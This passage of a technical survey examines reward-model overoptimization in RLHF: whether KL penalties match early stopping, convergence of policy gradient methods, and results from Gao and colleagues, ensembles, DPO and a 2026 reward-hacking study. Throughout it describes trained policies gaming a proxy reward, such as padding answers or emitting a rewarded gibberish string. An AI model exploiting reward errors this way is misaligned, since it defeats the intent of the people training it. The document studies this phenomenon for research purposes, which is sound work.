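In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved that softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the best answer when gradients are exact, while noting that any nearly deterministic policy has a gradient close to zero. Mei and colleagues then showed that the remaining shortfall in reward after t steps is at most 1/(c² × t), where c is the lowest probability the best answer has during the run. With c at 1.5 in a million, this bound is uninformative until t passes about 400 billion. Problems with many linked decisions can take even longer. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) construct cases that need an astronomically large number of steps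 even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy.

Natural policy gradient largely avoids the problem because its step doesn't scale with how common an answer is. In Agarwal and colleagues' convergence proof, the starting policy matters only through the KL of the best policy from it. This KL grows with the logarithm of the string's rarity, and here it is 9.2 nats. An ideal natural-gradient run gives the string as often as the padded answer at a time of 3.45, about a hundred thousand times sooner than the softmax run.

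### Discovery by sampling

Everything so far used exact averages over all three answers. A real run estimates them from the answers it happens to sample. At a probability of 0.0001, the chance that a batch of 256 outputs contains the string at all is

1 − 0.9999^256 = 2.5%

If the policy stayed at pi_0, 28 batches would give an even chance of seeing the string at least once, and 118 batches would give a 95% chance. But the policy moves towards padding in the meantime. By the checkpoint at 2.27 nats, the chance per batch is about one in 200, and when the string is least likely, it is about one in 2,600.

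With a step size of 1, a single appearance of the string in a batch of 256 raises its odds against padding by only about 1.6%. The softmax run needs many appearances, and each one is unlikely until several others have happened. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) describes the general difficulty and recommends drawing the training samples from a separate policy that gives every answer a reasonable probability. A developer who already suspects a particular exploit could do something similar by seeding batches with it, but that doesn't help with an exploit that nobody has thought of.

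Sampling also undoes much of the advantage of natural policy gradient. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) compared it with softmax policy gradient when each step uses only sampled answers. Softmax policy gradient still converges in probability to the best answer, but natural policy gradient can settle permanently on any answer, because each draw of a mediocre answer makes that answer more likely to be drawn again.

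The natural-gradient update divides each sampled score by the answer's probability to stay correct on average. With a step size of 0.1 and batches of 256, the padded answer's logit then rises by about 0.1 per step, while the string's logit doesn't change until a batch contains the string. The string's share shrinks as padding grows, and its expected number of appearances over an endless run adds up to only about 0.66. Roughly half of all runs would therefore never sample the string and would end in pure padding. In the other half, the first appearance adds at least 0.1 × 3 / (256 × 0.0001) = 11.7 to the string's logit, which raises its share above 90% in one step. Neither kind of run passes through the mixture of 54% padding and 22% string that the exact version reaches.

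Mei and colleagues note in the same paper that researchers often interpret PPO as an approximate natural policy gradient. PPO's clip would prevent such a large jump, but it doesn't help a run that never samples the string.

### A fixed-beta run that stops too soon

Slow discovery affects a sweep too. For example, the converged policy at 1/beta = 3 gives the string 22% of the time. But when this run is trained by softmax policy gradient with exact averages, by a time of about 30 it has balanced padding against the KL penalty as if the string did not exist. It pads 69% of the time, and proxy and gold rewards are both 0.69. KL is flat at 1.00 nat and penalized reward is flat at 0.36. The true optimum has a penalized reward of 0.44, but the run barely moves towards it until a time of about 2,000.

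Someone who stopped the run at time 200 could reasonably call it converged, since both quantities would have been steady for most of the run. They would record a gold reward of 0.69 instead of −0.11. With sampling, only about 4% of batches would contain the string during this plateau, so the training logs would show little sign that the run had not converged.

The false point also lies almost exactly on the trajectory's curve. Both policies give almost only ordinary and padded answers, and with just two answers the KL determines the proportion of each. A sweep of runs like this would agree closely with a trajectory because neither had found the string.

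Theory gives a rough idea of how long is long enough. A KL penalty is the same as an entropy bonus, a reward for varied answers, once beta × log pi_0(y) has been added to each answer's score. For the entropy bonus, Mei and colleagues' convergence-rate paper proves that the distance to the optimum shrinks at each step by at least a factor of

1 − step size × beta × (smallest probability of any answer)

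On the plateau the string's share is about 0.00015, so the distance is guaranteed to halve about every 13,500 units of time. In the example it shrinks much faster. But the smallest probability in the formula belongs to the answer that the run has had the least chance to try, and a language model's rarest answers have probabilities far below one in 10,000.

### What the example leaves out

The example's largest omission is generalization between answers. Each answer has its own logit, so learning to pad affects the string only through the average. A language model produces all its answers from one set of weights, so an update that makes one long, repetitive answer more likely will usually make similar ones more likely too.

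Suppose instead that half of every change to the padded answer's logit carries over to the string's, and vice versa. The wait then falls from about 370,000 to about 7,600. The checkpoint at 2.27 nats would still be almost pure padding, so the charts would still disagree there, but the decline would arrive within a run of plausible length. With complete carry-over, the ratio of string to padding would stay at 1 to 999 throughout the run, and a sweep couldn't change it either. If learning to write full, fluent answers made gibberish less likely, the coupling would be negative and the wait would be longer than in the original example.

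The trap can persist even when a policy's outputs share weights. Mei and Osband trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct label. They first pushed the network towards one wrong digit for between 1 and 10,000 steps, then trained it by policy gradient for 10,000 steps. The longer the initial push, the more errors remained at the end. Because the network had only ten possible answers and was deliberately started in a corner, the experiment is weak evidence of how often language models get stuck without such a push.

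Agarwal and colleagues' guarantees for policies with shared parameters include a related error term. Training estimates the value of answers from those the policy currently samples, and the term measures how badly that estimate fits the situations a better policy would reach and the answers the current policy rarely tries. The term is zero when each answer has its own logit and the gradients are exact, but its size for a language model is unknown.

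Rare exploits in a language model also have many variants. A particular string of gibberish may have a probability far below one in a trillion, while similar gibberish turns up once in 10,000 outputs, and the policy can learn from any variant. Some variants are milder, such as an answer that repeats its last sentence once. If the proxy scores each degree of repetition slightly above the one before, the policy can reach extreme repetition gradually, without a long wait at any stage.

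PPO usually runs on Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a plateau with tiny gradients may not last as long as the example suggests. The digit network also used Adam, though, and still recovered slowly. A real chart also averages over thousands of prompts, each with its own rare answers and waiting time, so sudden jumps on single prompts would blur into a smooth decline. The average curve would then look much like one from a policy that had moved steadily along the tilted family.

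## What did the first direct comparison find?

The claim that a KL penalty has the same effect as stopping early comes from one short subsection of the overoptimization paper by Gao and colleagues. They trained policies against the same proxy at several KL penalties and found that gold reward depended only on the policy's KL from its starting point, but proxy reward also depended on the penalty. The gold reward result gave people a reason to replace a sweep of penalties with one long run, while the proxy reward result gave them a reason to doubt that the two produce the same policies.

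### The experiment

The comparison used the setting of InstructGPT, a group of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The prompts covered a broad range of written requests. The reference policy, pi_0, was a GPT-3 model trained for two passes over example answers written by people. The reward models were also GPT-3 models.

Gao and colleagues held back 10% of the 100,000 pairs labelled by the gold model to check how well each proxy predicted labels outside its training data. For the penalty test, they fixed the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each, trained with PPO, and varied only the KL penalty. They mostly kept PPO's default settings, and they warn that other settings might produce different trends.

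To put the scores on common scales after training, they made the usual shift that sets pi_0's average to zero and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. They multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that the gaps between its scores matched the gold model's confidence as closely as possible.

### A formula for runs without a penalty

In all their other reinforcement learning experiments beta was zero. Gold reward in those runs followed

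gold = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of KL, and a and b are constants. The a term is the steady gain from optimizing the proxy. The b term is the loss from exploiting its errors, which grows a little faster than d and eventually wins.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d. It falls back to pi_0's level at d = exp(a/b), where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, whatever a and b are. With the made-up values a = 0.25 and b = 0.1, gold reward peaks at 0.45 at a KL of 20 nats and returns to zero at 148 nats.

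Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size of proxy, while b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak's position is very sensitive to b. In the example, lowering b from 0.1 to 0.0875 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41. The formula can't be right close to pi_0, where its slope is infinite. The alternatives they tried with a finite slope either extrapolated worse to high KL or needed another constant.

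KL in the unpenalized runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so checkpoints saved at regular intervals are about evenly spaced in d, the square root of KL. If a run of 100 checkpoints ends at 100 nats, about half of them lie at or below 25 nats.

They found no satisfactory formula for proxy reward, although it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. Every run used to fit the gold formula had a beta of zero, so the formula describes checkpoint trajectories. Applying it to the converged policies of a sweep relies on the penalty test.

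### What the penalty changed

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL for runs with different KL penalties, and the curves overlapped. A penalized run's gold reward stopped changing earlier in training, at a value the unpenalized run passed through as its KL increased. They therefore compared the penalty to early stopping.

At the same KL, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score than runs without one. Gold reward was the same, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider with a penalty, and the researchers therefore set beta to zero in all their other experiments. They say they don't know why PPO's own limit on step size, which also holds KL down, seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

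The match they found therefore applies only to gold reward plotted against KL. The curves of gold reward against proxy reward must have differed, because a penalized run reaches any given proxy score at a lower KL. Suppose a developer used one long unpenalized run to estimate the gold reward at a proxy score of 1, then applied that estimate to a penalized policy with the same score. The estimate would be too high if gold reward was still rising with KL, and too low if it was falling.

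An example with invented numbers can show how easily anyone could have seen a difference in gold reward. Suppose that the unpenalized run follows the formula above with a = 0.25 and b = 0.1, that its proxy reward is 0.25 × d, and that a penalty raises proxy reward by a fifth at every KL. The table gives the penalized run's gold reward if gold reward depends only on KL, as Gao and colleagues concluded, and if it depends only on the proxy score.

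| KL | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, with penalty | Gold with penalty, if KL decides it | Gold with penalty, if the proxy score decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 81 | 2.25 | 2.70 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Up to the peak, the last two columns differ by at most 0.02, which noise could easily hide. They separate clearly only on the falling part of the curve, so an overlap at low KL is weak evidence that KL is what matters.

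The idea that the proxy score decides gold reward has some support. Gao and colleagues found something like it when they compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to reach the same gold reward, so the two methods' curves against KL were very different. Plotted against proxy reward, the curves were much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward. They concluded that KL is an inadequate measure of the amount of optimization and should not be used to compare different optimizers. In the penalty test, by contrast, the curves matched against KL and differed against proxy reward, so neither axis puts every method on one curve.

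### Which policies the plot contains

The penalty figure shows whole training runs, so most of its points are checkpoints. KL levelled off only in the runs with higher penalties. The last points of those runs are close to what a fixed-coefficient sweep would contain, and they fell on the same gold curve as the checkpoints of the other runs. The figure therefore compares the two methods for average gold reward at those KLs.

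Higher penalties hold the policy closer to pi_0, though, so the runs that settled are towards the left of the chart. Every point further right comes from a run that had not settled, so that part of the figure compares one trajectory with another. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) is closer to a grid of final policies. It plots reward model scores against KL at the end of training for a range of penalties, but includes no trajectory for comparison.

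The figure also shows only averages, and the experiment didn't compare the answers themselves. In the three-answer example of the previous section, the converged policy had more proxy reward and less gold reward than the checkpoint at the same KL. Gao and colleagues' penalized runs had more proxy reward and the same gold reward, so something different probably happened, but it is hard to say what without reading the answers.

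### What Gao told readers

Leo Gao announced the paper on an online forum. One reader there had expected a KL penalty and early stopping to have different effects and was surprised that the gold curves overlapped. The reader wrote that the gold curves alone would suggest that the two procedures learn about the same policy. The proxy curves show that they learn different policies that happen to get about the same gold score.

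The reader then argued that a very large proxy with plenty of training data closely approximates the gold model. A penalty that gives more proxy reward per nat should then also give more gold reward per nat, so the gold curves should separate.

Gao replied that he didn't have a great answer. He guessed that runs with a higher penalty take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that "those extra steps do something weird". If so, the extra proxy reward may come entirely from additional exploitation during those steps, and it would disappear once the proxy was good enough. He and the reader agree that gold and proxy must behave alike when the proxy is nearly perfect, but the reader expects the penalty to help both, while Gao suggests that it may help neither. Repeating the test with proxies of different sizes would show who is right, but Gao and colleagues used only one size.

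There is some reason to side with the reader, because a policy can waste KL even when the proxy has no errors. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise its KL without raising either reward. Suppose pi_0 gives two equally good answers to a prompt with probability one half each. A policy that always gives the same one has moved 0.69 nats from pi_0 with no gain in reward. A KL penalty discourages such changes, and would do so even with a perfect proxy.

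If less waste were the whole explanation, a penalized run would reach every point of the gold curve at a lower KL, including the peak. The overlap suggests this didn't happen, which favours Gao's guess. But as the table shows, the shift in KL would be almost invisible before the decline, so the published result isn't precise enough to decide between the two explanations.

A second reader asked whether an unpenalized model stopped at a given KL is equivalent, on the gold model, to a penalized model that converged to the same KL, and whether this equivalence had been quantified. Gao answered that they had only observed that the gold curves overlap, so early stopping alone could reach any point on the KL–gold frontier. The reader also asked how far the early-stopped and penalized policies were from each other. That distance would have been the most direct evidence on whether the policies were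 the same, but Gao didn't have the figure to hand.

He also had no data to hand on how varied the outputs were, but said that entropy, a measure of variety, typically falls roughly linearly during training. Asked about trends in the text of the answers, he said they hadn't done much qualitative analysis.

Gao was less confident in this result than in the others in the paper. He explained on the forum that other hyperparameters had not always led to the same behaviour, but that he had also seen it replicated in other environments. He didn't name the hyperparameters, so the warning is hard to act on. The 2023 conference version by Gao and colleagues keeps both the claim and the warning.

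*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, though training may take more steps to reach that KL. Gao and colleagues' runs contradict this, since the penalty did not change gold reward at a given KL and widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The textbook's claim could still hold for other PPO settings.

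### The reading in Conditioning Predictive Models

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss the result in *Conditioning Predictive Models* because they want to know whether a language model trained on human feedback is still a text predictor, which training has merely conditioned on the answers being good, or has become an agent that pursues reward. They call the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis.

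The mathematical case for it comes from *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). The optimum of the penalized objective is the tilted policy, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as a Bayesian update with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A smaller beta corresponds to stronger evidence. If real training reached this optimum, a KL penalty would ensure that the model remained a conditioned predictor.

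Hubinger and colleagues note that in the penalty test, explicit penalties yielded more proxy reward at the same KL but no more true reward. Like the forum reader, they infer that the penalized runs learned a different policy. They say their hypothesis concerns how a model generalizes, which its reward doesn't determine. They still think the most likely explanation is that the kind of KL regularization doesn't matter much, as long as there is some. Early stopping and PPO's limit on each step are both forms of KL regularization. They don't believe Korbak and colleagues' theorem covers either, but they consider limiting results only suggestive of practice.

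Their conclusion seems to me stronger than their evidence supports. If generalization is the concern, the finding that the policies differ should count for more than the finding that one gold model scored them equally. They also mention another sign that real training misses the theoretical optimum: models trained by reinforcement learning often settle on one high-reward way of answering and stop exploring others that are equally good. A tilted policy would keep answers with equal scores in the same proportions as pi_0, so this collapse is wasteful in the same way as dropping one of two equally good answers.

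### How much the claim supports

In the penalty test, the unpenalized run had less proxy reward than a penalized run at the same KL. By the overlay test from the theory, the unpenalized run's checkpoints therefore weren't tilted policies for any beta, and the penalized runs may not have been either. So the overlap in gold reward must have some cause other than the ideal equivalence, and that cause may not be present with another proxy or optimizer.

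The proxy gap also gives a rough estimate of a policy's KL from the tilted policy, which Gao didn't have. At matched KL from pi_0, this distance is the policy's shortfall from the maximum proxy reward divided by the slope of the ideal proxy–KL curve. In the invented table, the gap at 20 nats is 0.22 and the penalized curve's slope there is about 0.034 per nat. If the penalized run had reached the maximum, the unpenalized checkpoint would be 6.7 nats from the tilted policy, a third of its KL from pi_0. If the true maximum were higher and the curve had the same shape, the checkpoint would be further from the tilted policy.

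Anyone with the original data could do this calculation properly. They could also check whether the penalized runs had reached the maximum of their objective, where the slope of the ideal curve equals beta. Gao and colleagues rescaled the proxy scores after training, so beta would need the same rescaling before the comparison.

This undercuts one use they make of their own result. They found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimized by about the same amount, with gold reward peaking at almost the same KL. They suggest that Korbak and colleagues' theory might explain this, because a larger policy would just be a better prior. That theory is about policies trained with a KL penalty. These runs had none, but they say in a footnote that the two are equivalent in their setting. However, the theory describes the policy itself, and equal gold reward doesn't make an unpenalized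 checkpoint a Bayesian posterior. The proxy curves indicate that it isn't one.

One run gave the same curve of average gold reward against KL as several runs did, including at the points where high-penalty runs had converged. This is evidence that a developer who only wants that curve can use one run's checkpoints to find the rise and perhaps the peak, in a setup close to this one. It is much weaker evidence about the decline that a sweep would show, because the low-penalty runs had not converged.

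The conference version adds that a synthetic gold model can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. At 1.2 billion parameters, the proxy in the penalty test was near the top of the range of sizes tested. The proxy and gold model were both GPT-3 models, and an error they shared would raise both scores. The penalized policies might have gained their extra proxy reward with answers that people would have marked down, and the gold curves would still have overlapped.

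## What have later studies found about the curves?

Most later experiments tried to prevent overoptimization and charted it only incidentally. The penalty test by Gao and colleagues left open whether converged policies on the declining part of the curve match checkpoints at the same KL. Several of the later studies bear on this question because they trained policies at a range of KL penalties and measured quality along the way. Nearly all of them found that quality rose and then fell, in both kinds of chart. In weakly penalized runs, the final policy was often much worse than an earlier checkpoint, and few of those final policies had clearly converged.

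### Early sweeps with human judges

The earliest sweeps were small because people graded the outputs. Stiennon and colleagues found the rise and fall already described. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then swept the KL penalty coefficient for InstructGPT, in an appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Coefficients of 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results.

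The two ends of that range probably failed because a coefficient of 2 held the policy too close to pi_0 and a coefficient of 0 let it drift too far. A run of ordinary length won't reach the exact optimum at 0, so that point is the last checkpoint of an unfinished run.

### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues rebuilt Gao and colleagues' setup with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion and the standard proxy 44 million. In many runs they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels before training the proxies, because human annotators disagree about that often.

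They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, then combined the five scores either by taking the lowest or by subtracting a multiple of their variance from their average. If four proxies score an answer 1 and a faulty one scores it 6, the plain average is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the average minus half the variance is 0. A policy therefore gains little from fooling one proxy. The combined score stays fixed during policy training, as a single proxy's does, so both charting methods still apply.

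With noisy labels and a single proxy reward model, gold reward stopped declining only at a KL penalty of 0.2, and the policy reached a considerably lower gold reward at that penalty. With either conservative ensemble, a penalty of 0.01 stopped the decline without noticeably lowering gold reward.

A strong penalty can lower the final gold reward simply by stopping the policy early on a curve that all the runs share, so the lower reward with a penalty of 0.2 doesn't show that the penalty lowered the curve itself. On the invented curve from the previous section, gold reward peaks at 0.45 at a KL of 20 nats. A run that settles at 1 nat never declines and ends at 0.25. A run that passes the peak and stops at 81 nats loses 40% of its best score but still ends higher, at 0.27.

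Coste and colleagues plot gold reward against KL for single proxies at several penalties, but they discuss the final scores and not whether the curves coincide. Two of their statements are hard to reconcile with a single shared curve. The decline in gold reward disappeared only at a penalty of 0.2, yet single proxies got their best final score at 0.01. They also seem to have tested 0.1. If gold reward depended only on KL, a declining run at 0.1 would already be past the peak, and a run at 0.01, which drifts further, should have ended lower still, but it ended higher. Runs with weaker penalties may have had more gold reward at the same KL, which would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty widens the gap between proxy and gold. This evidence is thin because each score averages over five proxies with one run apiece, and the proxies differed a lot. Under best-of-n sampling, the proxy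 with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

It is also doubtful that the runs had converged. Each lasted 3,000 PPO steps, and the learning rate apparently fell to a tenth of its starting value. The policy moved more slowly with 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, so Coste and colleagues extended those runs to 6,000 steps, and the advantage of the ensembles became clearer. The ranking of methods at 3,000 steps therefore depended partly on when training stopped. They also ran one extension to 10,000 steps, at a penalty of 0.01 with the 44-million-parameter proxies, and the ensembles' gold reward stayed near its best. This is the paper's closest thing to a convergence test, but it covers only one penalty. If the curve is flat, gold reward could also stay steady while KL keeps changing.

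The KL values on Coste and colleagues' horizontal axis also aren't comparable with Gao and colleagues'. Coste and colleagues found the direct estimate of KL, the average log-ratio, too noisy, and it can come out negative, so they used half the average squared log-ratio. The two estimates agree closely only for small changes, so two policies at the same true KL could appear far apart on the chart. In the three-answer example, the trajectory's checkpoint and the converged policy both lie at 2.27 nats. The squared formula would put the checkpoint at 2.7 and the converged policy at 7.4, because squaring gives great weight to a rare string whose probability has grown two-thousandfold. If the formula applies to whole answers, as written, their cut-off of 150 corresponds to a true KL of at most 17 nats. If their code adds up the squares token by token, the distortion is different.

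According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which cites *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), ensembles also don't stop a policy from exploiting a spurious feature that all the proxies reward, because the proxies don't disagree about it. An ensemble's curve can therefore stay flat for a long time and still turn down later.

### Methods with no separate reward model

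Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preference pairs. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), training compares how much more probable each answer has become than it was under pi_0. The gap is the log-ratio for the preferred answer minus the log-ratio for the rejected one, and the loss is

−log σ( beta × gap )

This works because we can rearrange the formula for the tilted policy to find the reward that a policy implies, which is beta × log(pi / pi_0) plus a constant for each prompt. The loss trains this implied reward to agree with the labels.

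PPO keeps the proxy reward model fixed while the policy moves towards its optimum, whereas every DPO checkpoint is already the optimal policy, under the KL penalty, for the reward it implies. That implied reward changes with each update. An early DPO checkpoint is therefore like a policy fully optimized against a partly trained reward model, and may be a poor substitute for a checkpoint from a PPO run.

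DPO's loss may also have no minimum. If each pair has one label and the network can fit all of them, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, and KL never has to level off. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses (beta × gap − 1)² instead, which is smallest at a gap of 1/beta, or 10 nats when beta is 0.1. SLiC stops widening the gap once beta × gap reaches 1, but unlike IPO it doesn't shrink a gap that is already past that point. In the experiments, IPO reached lower KL than the other two at the same beta and its performance declined less, while DPO and SLiC performed about equally well.

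The experiments used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. Each policy's score was how often GPT-4, the gold judge, preferred its summary to the one in the dataset. All three methods showed the hump when only the final policies were compared. At the same beta, the smallest model drifted much further and its score began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. The same beta can therefore put models of different sizes on opposite sides of the peak.

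The loosely constrained runs did best about a quarter of the way through their single pass over the data. A sweep records only the end of such a run, where KL is high and the win rate is poor, so it misses the better policy from earlier in the run. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward predicted win rates well, so a developer couldn't have found this peak from the training logs.

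The sweep still finds the peak if a run at a larger beta finishes with the same KL and win rate as the quarter-way checkpoint. The plot that adds four checkpoints from each run to the final policies has the right data to test this, but Rafailov and colleagues used it to check the shape of the curve. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, though a quadratic in the square root of KL did about as well. This good fit suggests that the endpoints and checkpoints fall in the same broad band, but a consistent gap of a few points between them would look like ordinary scatter around the curve.

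### A frontier of final policies

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* contains a clear example of a chart of endpoints. Its method, KLQ, trains a network to predict how much reward will follow each possible next token, net of the KL penalty, then computes the policy from those predictions with the tilted-policy formula. The paper compares KLQ with PPO on Reddit summaries and single-turn dialogue, using policies with one billion parameters. The chart plots the policies' final proxy reward against KL and does not show gold reward.

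The two algorithms' frontiers were very similar, and the researchers attributed most of the remaining differences to noise, mainly because proxy reward didn't rise steadily with KL along the frontier. Proxy reward and KL rise together among exact optima, so this is a useful check on any sweep. If one run has higher KL but lower proxy reward than another, either the measurement is noisy or at least one of the two runs hadn't reached its optimum.

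Both explanations are plausible here. Each run stopped after 75,000 sampled answers, with a learning rate that fell linearly, and the researchers lacked the computing power for longer runs or many repeats. Validation scores also fluctuated during training, so a single final measurement depends partly on chance. Averaging the last few checkpoints of each run would have made the frontier less noisy with almost no extra computation.

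The researchers then asked GPT-4o mini to compare the final answers of the two algorithms. It preferred KLQ's at every penalty on both datasets, most clearly at the higher penalties on summaries. So two sets of policies with much the same KL and proxy reward may have differed in quality. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found policies with different proxy rewards but the same gold reward. If both results hold up, neither the proxy curve nor the gold curve reliably predicts the other.

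The evidence for a difference is weak, however. The comparison used 32 prompts per penalty and dataset, each judged in both orders. The researchers drew 80% intervals, which would extend about 8 percentage points either side for 64 independent judgements. But the two orderings of one prompt aren't independent, and treating the 32 prompts as the sample widens the interval to about 11 points either side. The consistency across penalties is some evidence of a difference, but if the judge saw the same prompts each time, those comparisons aren't independent either.

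### A sweep with regular measurements

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides the most informative later data. It tested six KL penalties from 0 to 0.2 and measured KL and proxy accuracy every 50 steps. The policy was trained to summarize Reddit posts with Dr.GRPO instead of PPO. Dr.GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, eight in this case, and makes each answer more or less probable according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. It uses no helper network. The policy and proxy each had one billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The learning rate stayed constant, so its schedule couldn't create a false plateau.

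The researchers chose the penalty with the best gold win rate against human-written summaries, which was 0.01. Their results for that penalty show how far a final policy can fall below its own trajectory:

| Training method | Win rate of the final policy | Best win rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| None (the reference policy) | 15.7% | – |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 55.8% |
| DPO | 49.2% | 52.3% |
| Dr.GRPO with the researchers' correction | 60.0% | 62.1% |

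Picking the best of many noisy measurements slightly inflates any run's result, which could explain much of the gap in the last two rows but not a gap of 35 points. Gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100 nats and then collapsed. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so the policy had drifted by nearly 2 nats per token at the peak.

If the researchers picked 0.01 by its final win rate, no other penalty on the grid ended higher. A chart of endpoints would then peak at 21%, while one run's checkpoints reach 56%. The most likely reason is that the grid has no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1. If the spread of proxy scores stays roughly constant as the policy tilts, the KL of the converged policy is proportional to 1/beta², so a tenfold change in beta changes KL a hundredfold. A policy that would settle at 400 nats at one penalty would settle at 4 at the next, and the grid would miss a peak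 at 100. The researchers' comment that stronger penalties keep KL low at the expense of exploration fits this explanation.

This result shows that a sweep can badly underestimate the best policy available from a proxy, even when it covers a wide range of penalties. Trajectories don't have this problem, because one run passes through every KL on the way to its final one. The result doesn't prove that converged policies are worse than checkpoints at the same KL, since a run at a penalty of 0.02 or 0.03 might have settled near the peak with a win rate close to 56%.

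It is also unclear whether these policies converged. The researchers trained them for 2,000 steps and trained policies built on another family of models for 500, because proxy reward converged faster in that family. Convergence in proxy reward doesn't establish that KL had settled.

They also measured how often the proxy and gold models agreed on which of two answers from the policy was better. This accuracy fell towards 50% as KL grew. The theory predicts a link between accuracy and the peak in gold reward, because along the tilted family gold reward stops rising once higher proxy scores no longer go with higher gold scores. The match is only rough because accuracy counts every pair equally. If the proxy's mistakes are large, gold reward can fall while accuracy is still above 50%.

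The correction in the table's last row targets those mistakes. For each answer, the researchers compute how much the final layer of the reward model would have to change before the answer's score crossed the group's average:

radius = |score − group average| / distance of the answer's internal features from the group's average features

They then multiply the answer's effect on the policy by 1 − epsilon / radius, where epsilon is a threshold they set from each batch. Suppose epsilon is 0.1 and two answers lie at a feature distance of 4. An answer that scores 2 above average has a radius of 0.5 and keeps 80% of its effect. One that scores 0.2 above average has a radius of 0.05 and has its effect multiplied by −1, so training makes it less probable instead of more.

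With the same frozen proxy and the same beta, the corrected runs had higher proxy accuracy at every KL, and they matched or exceeded the gold reward of the uncorrected runs at a much lower KL. According to the study, the uncorrected run would still score below the corrected run's final policy if it were stopped at its peak. KL alone therefore doesn't determine gold reward when the update rule changes. Gao and colleagues changed only the penalty, so their narrower claim is compatible with this result.

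The height of the curve depends on the judge. The researchers regraded the same policies with Gemma-3-27B, which comes from a different model family than the policies, proxies and gold models. Uncorrected Dr.GRPO fell from 21.0% to 13.3%, and the corrected version from 60.0% to 43.7%. GPT-4.1 Nano gave higher scores than the original gold model, at 28.6% and 78.5%. The corrected version scored higher than the uncorrected one under all three judges, which suggests that a curve's broad features depend less on the judge than its exact values do.

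The collapse also depended on the setting. On summaries, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold judge, an uncorrected 3-billion-parameter policy finished at 89.9%, close to the best of its run and up from 35.6% for its reference policy. On a set of general instructions, the same kind of model finished at 42.3%, below its starting point of 47.9%.

### The pattern across studies

| Study | What it charted | Had the final policies converged? | How endpoints and checkpoints compare |
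|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Whole runs at several penalties | Only at the higher penalties | Gold curves overlap against KL; proxy curves differ |
| Coste and colleagues | Whole runs at several penalties, judged mainly by final scores | Doubtful; one extension to 10,000 steps, at one penalty | Final scores are hard to place on one shared curve |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Final policies at seven betas, then with four checkpoints from each run | No; one pass through the data | Same hump; loose runs end below their own peak |
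| *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* | Final policies only, on proxy reward | Doubtful; proxy reward doesn't rise steadily with KL | No checkpoints on the chart |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Runs at six penalties, measured every 50 steps | Doubtful; fixed number of steps | Final win rate 21%, best checkpoint 56%, same run |

Sweeps and trajectories produce gold curves of the same shape, but they can give very different estimates of how good the best policy is. Much of that difference comes from coarse grids and from runs that ended well past their peaks, so it is weak evidence about whether a penalty changes the policy at a given KL. Penalties strong enough to make a run converge have mostly kept the policy short of the decline, so these studies contain very few converged policies in the decline, where the two methods are most likely to differ.

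## Does the route to a given KL change the policy you get?

An idealized run passes only through tilted policies, even if its KL penalty changes, so its KL at any moment identifies its policy. This isn't guaranteed in real training, where KL can overshoot and come back, PPO's limit on each step can alter the path, the penalty can change, and some developers replace the reference policy halfway through. Experiments have found different rewards at the same KL in some of these cases.

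### When KL overshoots and comes back

Ordinary PPO assigns the whole proxy score to an answer's last token. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divided the score among the answer's tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how heavily its final layer draws on each token. The total score for each answer stayed the same, so the best policy did too.

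The two methods still took different routes. Chan and colleagues plotted mean proxy reward against mean KL over the course of training. With the spread-out reward, both rose fairly smoothly, and proxy reward was higher than with ordinary PPO at almost every KL. With ordinary PPO, KL climbed too far and then fell back as the run converged, so the path was hook-shaped.

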